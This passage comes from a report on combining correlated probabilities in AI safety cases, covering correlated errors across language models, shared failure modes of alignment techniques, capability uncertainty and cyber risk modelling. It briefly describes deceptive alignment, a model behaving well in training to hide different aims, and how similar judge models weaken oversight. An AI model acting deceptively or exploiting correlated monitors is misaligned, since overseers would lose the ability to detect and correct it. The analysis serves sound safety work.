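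A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An assessor is 90% sure that a system's specification is right. The system has passed formal verification, so it is safe if the specification is right. If the specification is wrong, the assessor gives the system a 50% chance of being safe. The assessor is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%, confident that the system is safe.

Testers then run the system many times and report no failures. Here "safe" means that failures are rare enough to meet a target, so even a safe system has only a 50% chance of getting through this long test without one. But the testers use the same specification to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose that if the specification is wrong, they never notice any failures.

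| Specification | System | Probability before testing | Chance of a clean report | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Safe | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Wrong | Safe | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | Unsafe | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The probability of a clean report is 0.55, and the probability that the report is clean and the system is safe is 0.50. Confidence in safety after a clean report therefore falls to 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or 91%. The clean report also makes it more likely that the testers could not recognise a failure, which weakens the verification leg too.

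This fall in confidence is correct, unlike the one that came from multiplying by the probability of a sideclaim. But whether a clean report lowers confidence depends on the numbers and on what the two legs share. If a safe system with the right specification were certain to pass, the report would give the assessor no new information, and confidence would stay at 95%. If the testers instead had an independent way to recognise failures, and an unsafe system had a 10% chance of passing, confidence would rise to 99%.

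Littlewood and Wright's result means that an assessor shouldn't assume additional favourable evidence always makes a claim safer to accept. They don't say how often adding a second leg to an argument lowers confidence in real assessments.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A developer might use one language model to check another, or ask several models and take the majority answer. Both methods are less reliable when the models fail on the same questions. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens, mainly with multiple-choice tests.

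Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 that were asked to rate job applicants' CVs. When two models on the second leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions had four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree 33% of the time.

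Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but models from different companies could also make the same errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. Mistakes in the tests' answer keys could explain part of this pattern, because models that give the right answer to a question with a wrong key are all marked wrong for the same answer.

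How often two models give the same answer when both are wrong is a different measure from how often both are wrong. Two models could each be wrong on 10% of questions and always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, yet be wrong together on only 1% of questions. The choice of wrong answer matters for a majority vote, but for two safeguards that each decide whether to block a request, the important figure is how often both miss a harmful one.

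*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a measure of model similarity that corrects for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A simpler measure of this kind scores that level of agreement as 0 and complete agreement as 1. Two such models that are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions would score 0.5, and both would be wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The paper's measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how much probability they give each option.

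They then had language models grade other models' answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, assessed 38 other models on about 8,700 questions each. Judges tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A favourable review from a similar model is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which matches Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy.

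*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, but weaker models could also have lowered the vote's accuracy. Comparing the vote with the average model would better show what voting gained.

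All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. Even if each model were wrong half the time, independent errors would leave all 15 wrong on only 0.003%. At least one model was right on the other 98.4%, which is well above the best model's score, so other models correctly answered questions that the best model missed. A vote can't make full use of this because the votes don't show which model is right. A set of filters could do better, since one correct alarm is enough to block a request, but each added filter also adds false alarms.

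These studies tested models on ordinary knowledge questions and CV ratings, so a safety case can't use their figures directly. But they give developers good reason not to assume that models from different companies will miss different things.

### Alignment techniques that could fail together

Alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as intended, can share weaknesses too. Developers often hope to combine several imperfect techniques so that one works where another fails. Adding more techniques gives no extra protection if they all have the same failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique might not provide safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques against seven failure modes.

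One failure mode in the comparison is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to hide different aims. This could defeat several methods that reward good behaviour, whether the reward comes from people or from another AI, because both kinds of rater judge the behaviour that the model shows.

A shared cause of failure sets a minimum for the joint risk. If there is a 5% chance of a condition that defeats all seven techniques, the chance that they all fail together is at least 5%, however well each one works otherwise.

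Dung and Mai reached their conclusions by reasoning about the techniques, not by measuring joint failures. They call the analysis exploratory and warn that it covers only a sample of techniques and failure modes. A developer can use it to decide where to look for dependence, but not to estimate how large a correlation is. They recommend that researchers prioritize techniques whose failures are likely to be uncorrelated with those of the leading ones.

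### What diversity still buys

Correlation reduces the benefit of a second safeguard without necessarily removing it. If two safeguards each fail with probability e, and their failures have correlation ρ, then:

P(both fail) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

| Correlation | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 0.0001% |
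| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 0.09% |
| 1 (always together) | 10% | 0.1% |

If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, adding the second cuts the risk by a factor of about five, instead of the ten expected if they failed independently. If each fails 0.1% of the time, the same correlation limits the reduction to a factor of about ten, instead of a thousand.

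On average, each of the 27 programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson's counts of joint failures imply that an average pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 54, which is far short of the 1,900 that independence would give but still a large improvement. A majority vote among three programs cut it by a factor of about 19 on average, compared with roughly 640 under independence.

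Adding a safeguard that fails independently of the existing one can reduce risk more than adding one that misses less on its own. In the hospital example, the copied filter missed 20% of harmful emails overall, but it and the model's refusals failed together 8% of the time. A filter built on another principle might miss 40% when tested alone, twice as many. If it failed independently of the refusals, which fail 10% of the time, both safeguards would fail together only 4% of the time.

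## How can uncertain capability be combined with separate failure scenarios?

Safeguards built on different principles still face the same AI model. If that model is better at hacking than its developer thought, every step of every attack that uses it becomes easier. Jackson and colleagues expect capabilities to be correlated, so a model that helps with writing malware probably also helps with avoiding detection. Capability is therefore a shared cause, like the cold that weakened both of *Challenger*'s O-rings, and the developer knows only roughly how capable the model is.

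Capability varies by degree, so the developer's knowledge of it is a range of more and less likely values. A failure scenario either happens or doesn't. To join the two, analysts often write down one probability for each step, with their doubt about capability already averaged in, and then multiply or add those figures. This does the averaging too early. The correct order is:

1. Fix capability at one value and estimate every step as if that value were known.
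2. Combine the steps into scenarios, and the scenarios into a total, at that value.
3. Repeat for the other values, then average the totals, weighting each by how likely its value is.

Written as an integral, the rule is:

P(harm) = ∫ P(harm | c) f(c) dc

Here c is the level of capability, f(c) describes how likely each level is, and the integral is a weighted average over all levels. Every step in calculating P(harm | c) uses the same c, and we average over c only once, at the end.

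### Three levels of capability

Suppose criminals use a model to attack a hospital. They have to get into its network and then shut down its computers. The developer thinks the model's hacking ability is low, medium or high, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These figures are invented. At any given level of ability, the two steps are independent and equally hard.

| Capability | Probability of this level | Each step succeeds | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
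|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | 0.116 | 0.067 | 0.165 |

Each step succeeds 11.6% of the time on average. An analyst who multiplied the two averages would put the chance of a shutdown at 0.116², or 1.3%. The true figure is 6.7%, about five times as high, because when the first step succeeds, the model is probably highly capable, and the second step usually succeeds too.

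If either step were instead enough on its own to get into the network, assuming independence would overestimate the probability of entry. It gives 21.9%, but the true figure is 16.5%, because the capability levels at which one route works are mostly those at which the other also works. The same hidden variable therefore makes the estimate too low at an AND gate and too high at an OR gate.

The algebra is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's for separately written programs, with capability in place of the difficulty of an input. The chance that both steps succeed is the square of the average chance for one step plus the variance of that chance across capability levels, which is 0.013 + 0.054 here. The more uncertain the developer is about capability, the larger the variance and the more the developer underestimates the chance that both steps succeed by multiplying the two averages.

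The error also grows with the number of steps. If an attack needed five such steps, multiplying the averages would give a probability of about 1 in 48,000, when the true figure is about 1 in 30.

About 95% of the 6.7% risk comes from the high capability level, which has only a one in ten chance of being the true level. A test that ruled out high capability would cut the risk to 0.34%, while a test that only distinguished low from medium would barely change it. An analyst who starts from the single figure of 11.6% per step cannot see this.

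### Several scenarios, attempts and victims

Averaging over capability levels within each scenario and then combining the scenarios as if they were independent gives the wrong result, even if each average is correct. Suppose a second attack, on a power company, also needs two steps with the same probabilities. Each attack succeeds 6.7% of the time. Treating the two as independent gives a 13.0% chance that at least one succeeds and a 0.45% chance that both do. Combining them at each capability level before averaging gives 9.3% and 4.1%. The chance that both succeed is therefore about nine times higher than the independent calculation gives.

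The expected number of successful attacks is 0.134 either way, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked. A developer whose safety case concerns expected yearly harm can therefore add the scenarios' averages, provided each one is right. The developer can't do this if the case concerns the chance of at least one catastrophe, or of several at once, because those chances depend on how the events are linked.

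Multiplying averages can also give the wrong expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the harm from each type of attack as the number of attempts per year times the chance of success times the harm per success. AI could raise any of the three. Suppose criminals make 10, 20 and 100 attempts a year at the low, medium and high levels, and each attempt has a single step with the success rates above. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 22, by the average success rate, 11.6%, gives 2.6 successes a year. The correct average is higher, at 8.7, because criminals make the most attempts when each attempt is most likely to succeed.

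Repeated attempts by one attacker also share a capability level. If criminals try a single step ten times, using the average success rate of 11.6% for each attempt gives a 71% chance of at least one success. Calculating that chance separately for each capability level and then taking the weighted average gives 35%. The result is lower because the model probably has low capability, in which case repeating the attempt helps little. This assumes that attempts are independent once the level is fixed, so an attacker who learns from failures would do better.

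### When capability varies continuously

Three levels are convenient but crude. In the continuous version, capability C follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Zero is the developer's middle guess. A step succeeds when

C + noise > t

where t is the step's difficulty. The noise covers everything peculiar to that step, such as luck or an unusual firewall, and it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Each step has its own noise, but all of them share C. At a known capability c, the step succeeds with probability Φ((c − t)/s), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. This probability climbs from near 0 to near 1 as capability rises, and the climb is steeper when s is small.

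Capability plus noise has a variance of 1 + s². Two steps share only C, which contributes 1 to that variance, so their underlying correlation is 1/(1 + s²). The table shows how this correlation affects two steps that each succeed 10% of the time on average. The threshold t varies by row to keep that average fixed.

| Noise (s) | Underlying correlation | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
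| 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| Extremely large | Near 0 | 1% | 19% |

When the noise is as large as the uncertainty about capability (s = 1), multiplying understates the chance of joint success by a factor of about three. The earlier formula for two safeguards uses the correlation between the successes themselves. Putting the underlying correlation of 0.5 into that formula would give 5.5% instead of 3.2%.

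Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, which nobody can estimate well. Because this model has one shared variable, the analyst needs only a difficulty and a noise level for each parameter.

An obvious objection is that capability has no natural scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no available measure has equal units, so a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. It adds that benchmark scores rank models roughly correctly but can't show how much better one model is than another.

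This objection matters much less for the averaging rule than for forecasts that extend a trend line, which depend on the size of the units. An analyst can stretch or squeeze the scale without changing the integral, as long as f(c) and the success curves are transformed in the same way. Rescaling can also turn any continuous distribution of capability into a standard normal one, so choosing a standard normal adds no further restriction. The substantive assumptions are that the noise is normal and that s is constant along the whole scale.

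A single capability variable may also be too few. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) ties some steps of an attack to Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and others to BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. It reports no suitable benchmark for tricking people. An analyst who is unsure how a future model will score needs a joint distribution over the two benchmark scores, because a model that does well on one will probably do well on the other. Averaging over each score separately would again ignore this dependence.

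### How earthquakes damage two pumps at once

Reactor analysts have used the same rule for earthquakes for decades. A hazard curve shows how often per year the shaking at a site exceeds a given strength. A fragility curve shows how likely a component is to fail at that strength. To get the yearly frequency of failure, the analyst subtracts neighboring points on the hazard curve to find how often the shaking falls within each narrow range of strengths, then multiplies each frequency by the chance of failure at that strength and adds up the results. Shaking strength corresponds to capability, and the fragility curve to a step's success curve.

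In this invented example, two identical pumps fail independently once the strength of shaking is fixed.

| Shaking | Earthquakes per year | One given pump fails | Both fail | Double failures per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Strong | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Extreme | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 81 |
| Total | 0.0111 | | | 91 |

A given pump fails in 1.8% of all these earthquakes. Squaring that figure and multiplying by the 0.0111 earthquakes per year gives fewer than four double failures per million years, about 4% of the correct total. As with capability, the rare extreme level accounts for most of the joint risk.

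Holding the strength of the shaking constant doesn't remove all the dependence. Identical pumps bolted to the same floor may share a weakness in their mountings, so if one fails at that strength, the other is more likely to fail too. A simple convention treats such pairs as always failing together and all other pairs as independent. More detailed methods split each component's uncertainty into a shared part and a separate part, as the noise model does. *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* (Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues, 2017) is a full US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on this problem. In an AI safety case, two steps might likewise both depend on something besides capability, such as how well the hospital maintains its computers. The analyst can then average over both capability and maintenance.

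The analogy is imperfect because earthquakes vary by chance from one to the next, while a particular AI model has one level of capability that the developer doesn't know. Analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Over many centuries, a site will experience moderate and extreme shaking in about the proportions that the hazard curve implies. The 6.7% in the hospital example is an average over possible capability levels, only one of which is real. The risk is 64% if capability is high and at most 1% if it is not, and the level would be the same in every further attack with that model. A safety case should therefore report the risk at each level beside the average, especially since more testing could reveal the true level.

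### Two valves with one unknown failure rate

*Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan, 1981) describes how dependence can arise even when no physical cause links two components. Suppose two valves of the same type fail independently with the same probability q, but the analyst is unsure of q. The chance that both fail is then the average of q², which is greater than the square of the average q.

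Suppose the analyst thinks q is either 0.0001 or 0.01, with equal probability. The average is 0.00505, and its square is about 26 in a million. The average of the squares is about 50 in a million, nearly twice as much. The difference comes from the analyst's uncertainty about q, not from any change in the valves. If one valve fails, the analyst learns that the type is probably unreliable, which raises the estimated probability that the other will fail too.

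The effect can be much larger. Analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the average of q² is seven times the square of the average q. For three valves, the average of q³ is about 360 times the cube of the average q.

The mistake is easy to make in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for each uncertain input many thousands of times. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends such simulations for AI. In each run, the computer should draw the shared rate once and use it for both valves. Drawing it separately for each valve treats the two rates as unrelated. The computer should likewise draw capability once per run and use that value for every step in every scenario.

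Not everyone accepts the larger figure. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that risk analysts misunderstand when data count as correlated, and that the usual treatment overestimates how often a group of components fails. They prefer to treat the data as uncorrelated, which they say is more realistic and still conservative.

Whether to draw a separate failure rate for each valve or one rate for all of them depends on what the distribution describes. Separate draws are right if it describes how rates differ from one valve to another, and a single draw is right if it describes the analyst's uncertainty about one rate that all the valves share. The second description fits an AI model better, because every attacker who uses the model is using the same one. Attacks that use different companies' models fall between the two cases.

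### How the same doubt gets discounted twice

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can help design a dangerous weapon, and a 30% chance of serious harm if it can. If there is no such risk without the capability, the total is:

0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

Suppose a developer asks an expert how likely serious harm is, and the expert answers 3%. The developer's evaluation team has separately estimated a 10% chance that the capability exists. Someone multiplies the two estimates and gets 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, or 0.3%. But the expert's 3% already included doubt about whether the model was capable enough, so the result is ten times too low even though both inputs were right.

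Murray and colleagues quote a formula in which this could easily happen. It comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

This is the conditional chain again, and it is correct if the second and third figures are conditional. An expert asked only "How likely is misuse?" may not give the conditional probability the formula requires. Wisakanto and colleagues place likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude rather than giving exact probabilities. This is sensible when data are scarce, but the bands don't hide a tenfold error.

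The safest way to ask experts is to state the condition in the question: "Assume that the model can do this. How likely is serious harm in the next year?" It also helps to ask separately for the overall probability of harm and compare the two answers. If an expert answers 3% to both, the expert either is sure the model has the capability or has misread one of the questions.

Developers can make the opposite mistake and treat a conditional figure as the total, which in this example gives 30% instead of 3%. A third mistake, like the earlier one with sideclaims, is to leave out the second branch, the risk that remains if the capability is absent.

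*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters. Its estimates can be used in a calculation that covers both branches, where models reach a capability and where they don't. The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% per year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

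Suppose a developer assigns those capabilities a 20% probability (an invented figure) and takes 0.3% as the risk without them. The total risk is 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.3%, or 0.54%. Leaving out the second term gives 0.3%, the same as the risk without the capabilities, as if a 20% chance of much greater danger added nothing.

Anyone using the survey has to know whether the baseline figure already allows for the chance of new capabilities. If someone's 0.3% did, it would be that person's total risk, and the calculation above would count the risk from new capabilities twice. That person also could not consistently put the chance of the capabilities above 20%, because a 1.5% risk given the capabilities would then push the total over 0.3% even with no other risk. Survey medians come from different people, so they need not meet this limit.

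In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts considered thirteen capability scenarios. Asking about each scenario separately keeps the forecast of harm separate from the forecast of capability, so a developer can later revise one without asking about the other again. But the scenarios can overlap, because a model that matches top virologists on one test has probably reached other capabilities on the list. Adding up the increase in risk from each scenario would therefore count some of the increase several times.

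The Forecasting Research Institute extended the method when an organisation called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists recorded in advance how each possible result would change their estimate of biological risk. Once the trial is finished, a developer can look up the conditional estimate for its result, and the forecasters can't adjust their reasoning to suit that result.

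The same evidence can also be counted twice. Suppose a model fails a hacking test, and the evaluation team lowers its probability of high capability from 0.3 to 0.1. The expert who estimates harm may have seen the same result and lowered the harm estimate too. The expert can avoid this by explicitly estimating harm on the assumption that the model has high capability, because a failed test is no reason to think that a model with that capability would do less harm with it.

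### What is lost by cutting capability into levels

Any division into levels treats everything within a level as the same. In the three-level example, suppose the analyst had used only two levels. The chance that both steps succeed depends on which two the analyst merges:

| Levels used | Both steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Low, medium and high | 6.7% |
| Low and medium merged, high separate | 6.5% |
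| Low separate, medium and high merged | 3.0% |
| All merged | 1.3% |

Merging low and medium hardly matters, because neither adds much risk. Merging medium with high more than halves the answer, because success rates of 10% and 80% become a single rate of 27.5%. An analyst with time for only a few levels should draw the boundaries where the success rates change fastest. When the steps are equally affected by capability, coarser levels can lower the AND result but never raise it. An analyst can therefore check whether the levels are fine enough by splitting one and seeing whether the total rises.

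AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use one or two thresholds, which Murray and colleagues point out apply to capability and not to risk. Companies also set their thresholds differently. Anterola and colleagues compared frameworks from three companies and found that OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks depended on what a model could do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depended on additional expected harm. A model could cross the first without crossing the second. If one expert uses OpenAI's definition to estimate the chance that a model is "above the threshold", and another uses Google DeepMind's to estimate the harm from such a model, multiplying their estimates doesn't give the expected harm under either definition.

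A recent dispute at Anthropic shows how much a single threshold can hide. The company's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as AI progress at least twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, with AI as the plausible cause. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic told investors in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it, based on the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

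*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate was about twice the historical rate, but that nothing from 1.3 to 3 times would have surprised METR. The threshold therefore lies in the middle of the plausible range, and recording only whether it was crossed treats 2 the same as 3 and 1.3 the same as 1.9. METR also found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range themselves.

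Companies still need thresholds to decide whether to add safeguards, but they can apply them at the end. They can work through the scenarios for the whole range of possible capability levels, average the results once, and then compare the resulting risk with a limit.

### Why estimates made months apart don't fit together

A safety case often combines figures from different dates, such as those from a spring expert survey, a summer safeguard test and a capability evaluation run the week before release. Each figure describes the models people had or expected at the time.

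In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest measurements of how fast models are changing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, two estimates made six months apart refer to models whose time horizons differ by a factor of about three.

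The pace of improvement has changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or growing a little over threefold a year. Even if two experts agreed about today's models, they would expect very different models a year from now if one had the older trend in mind and the other had the newer one.

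Forecasters who follow the field closely have had to revise their views within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction made when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. The median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. About a month later, a new model was measured at about 12 hours, so more than half of the expected doublings had already happened. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of Lifland's group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, all of the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

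The effect on a risk model can be large. Suppose an expert estimates the first step of the hospital attack at 11.6% when the probabilities of low, medium and high capability are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Six months later, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and another expert estimates the second step at 28.3%. Multiplying the two estimates gives 3.3%, but the correct figure at the later date is 19.6%, about six times as high. Updating the first estimate would raise the product only to 8.0%. The rest of the error comes from averaging each step over the capability levels before multiplying.

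If the experts had instead given a success rate for each capability level, the developer could have kept those rates and changed only the probabilities of the levels, with one change covering every scenario. The rates also go out of date, but for other reasons, such as hospitals improving their defences or attackers changing tactics. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that estimates should be updated when there is substantive new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, and not only on a fixed schedule. A safety case can make such updates practical by recording the date of each estimate and the model its author had in mind.

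The current level of capability is harder to estimate than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals more than four months of progress at the current pace.

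*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a far wider gap between benchmarks and everyday work. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published for internal research tasks. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about 18 months of growth at METR's current rate.

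Both measurements could be right despite a gap this size, because the tasks differ. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while research inside a company is messier. But if an expert estimates the chance of a successful attack by a model with a 20-hour time horizon on benchmarks, and the evaluation team reports a time horizon on real work, the developer would read that chance from the wrong part of the curve. The experts who estimate the steps and the team that measures the model therefore need to define time horizon using the same test and the same success rate.

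## How do current AI risk models treat dependence?

Several research groups now tie their estimates to named benchmark tasks so that every expert has the same AI model in mind, which removes one large source of hidden dependence. The calculations still treat many other linked quantities as independent, partly by choice, because measuring the links would take scarce data and expert time.

### From a benchmark task to a yearly loss

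Murray and colleagues build their risk models in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Pick a benchmark whose tasks resemble each part of the attack.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI model of a given ability.
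6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation.

For cyberattacks, the expected yearly loss is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the fifth step, experts imagine an AI model that reliably solves a given benchmark task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. They might estimate, for example, the chance that a crime group with full access to the model could write a certain kind of malware. Experts repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating each estimated quantity to benchmark performance. Every estimate therefore assumes a stated level of capability, as the averaging rule requires.

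### How the gates combine attack techniques

The models use three kinds of gate. Suppose attackers have two techniques, which work 40% and 20% of the time (invented figures).

| Gate | When it applies | What it assumes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attackers need both techniques | The second figure already allows for any link with the first | 8% |
| OR | Either is enough, and they can try both | The techniques succeed independently | 52% |
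| CHOICE | Either is enough, but they can try only one | The choices are mutually exclusive | 30%, if they pick each half the time |

The CHOICE gate prevents overcounting. A thief who gets data out through an insider may not be able to risk a second method, but an OR gate would still count the second attempt.

For steps in a sequence, risk models estimate the probability of each step conditional on success at earlier steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine kinds of attack. It asks experts how likely each step is to succeed, given the benchmark level and success at the previous step. The paper argues that conditioning on only the previous step is enough, because the attack fails if any step fails.

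That holds if success at one step guarantees that all the earlier ones succeeded. Otherwise it can fail, and the paper notes that the order of steps in the model need not match the order in a real attack. Suppose the first and third steps both depend on evading the same antivirus software, so they always succeed or fail together, while the second depends on guessing an unrelated password. Each step succeeds half the time. The whole attack then succeeds 25% of the time, but an expert who estimates the third step assuming only that the second succeeded will say 50%, and multiplying the three estimates gives 12.5%. Asking experts to assume that every earlier step succeeded would avoid this error.

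### Rules against redundant steps

Murray and colleagues tell modellers to leave out any step that can fail only for a reason an earlier step already covers, any step that helps an attack but isn't necessary to it, and any step whose outcome would send the attack down a different path.

The cyber models illustrate the rule against redundancy. They take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. Two of these are "execution", which means running malicious code on the victim's computers, and "defense evasion". If antivirus software stops 40% of attacks and an analyst counts it under both tactics, the estimated chance of getting past it falls from 60% to 36%, which makes the risk look too low. In some scenarios, the team therefore left out defense evasion or set its success rate to 100%.

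The team sometimes also fixed the success rate at 100% for reconnaissance, in which attackers research their targets. Attackers who fail at this stage never launch an attack, so their failures already lower the number of attempts. But AI might also improve the research, which would help with later steps. With the rate fixed, the total includes that benefit only if experts remember to raise their estimates for those steps.

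### Why the simulation samples one expert at a time

Experts tend to disagree in the same way across a whole model, so someone who thinks AI is very useful for one step probably thinks so for the others. In each run, the simulation therefore picks one expert at random and uses only that person's estimates.

Suppose an attack has five steps. One expert gives each step an 80% chance of success, and another gives each 20%. Calculating the chance of a successful attack for each expert and then averaging the two results gives (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ÷ 2, or 16.4%. Averaging the experts at each step first gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The first figure is right if one of the two experts is right about the whole attack and nobody knows which.

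The simulation handles each expert's own uncertainty differently. For each quantity, it fits a distribution to the expert's best guess and range, then draws a value from it. The draws share a benchmark level but are otherwise independent. Yet an expert who has underestimated the number of attackers may well have underestimated the damage for the same reason.

Ignoring this link makes the final range too narrow. Suppose an expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Their product could then be wrong by a factor of about seven if the errors are independent, but by a factor of 27 if they are perfectly correlated. When the errors are positively correlated, drawing each value separately also makes the average loss too low, as it did for the two valves with one unknown failure rate.

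### Which way the admitted gaps push the total

Murray and colleagues state several simplifications openly. The table shows the effect of three of them, using invented figures.

| What the calculation ignores | Example | Calculated | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes that nobody listed | Listed routes work 1% of the time, and an unlisted one independently works another 1% | 1% | 2% |
| A link between the number of attackers and their success | Either 100 attackers succeed 10% of the time or 300 succeed 30% of the time, with equal probability | 40 successes | 50 successes |
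| A link between alternative paths | Two paths each work 20% of the time, and when one works, the other does half the time | 36% | 30% |

Risk modellers usually include a "leak" term, a small probability that the attack succeeds by a route the model doesn't list. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. This can only lower the result, and the relative error is largest when the listed routes rarely work, whereas a leak of 1% would barely change a total of 50%.

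They also don't measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. Leaving it out makes their estimate of expected loss too low. The benchmark level and the sampling of one expert at a time already capture part of this covariance, so only the part within one expert's estimates at a given capability level is missing.

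Assuming that alternative paths are independent usually makes the total too high instead. Murray and colleagues calculate any step that paths share only once, which removes the most obvious link between them. Any remaining overestimate is limited, because treating two paths as independent can at most double the estimated chance that at least one works. The other two errors have no such limit, so the three together probably make the total too low, though nobody has measured their net effect.

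### What the nine cyber models found

The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to states spying on governments. In seven of them, the expected yearly loss was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others mainly from a higher chance of success or greater damage.

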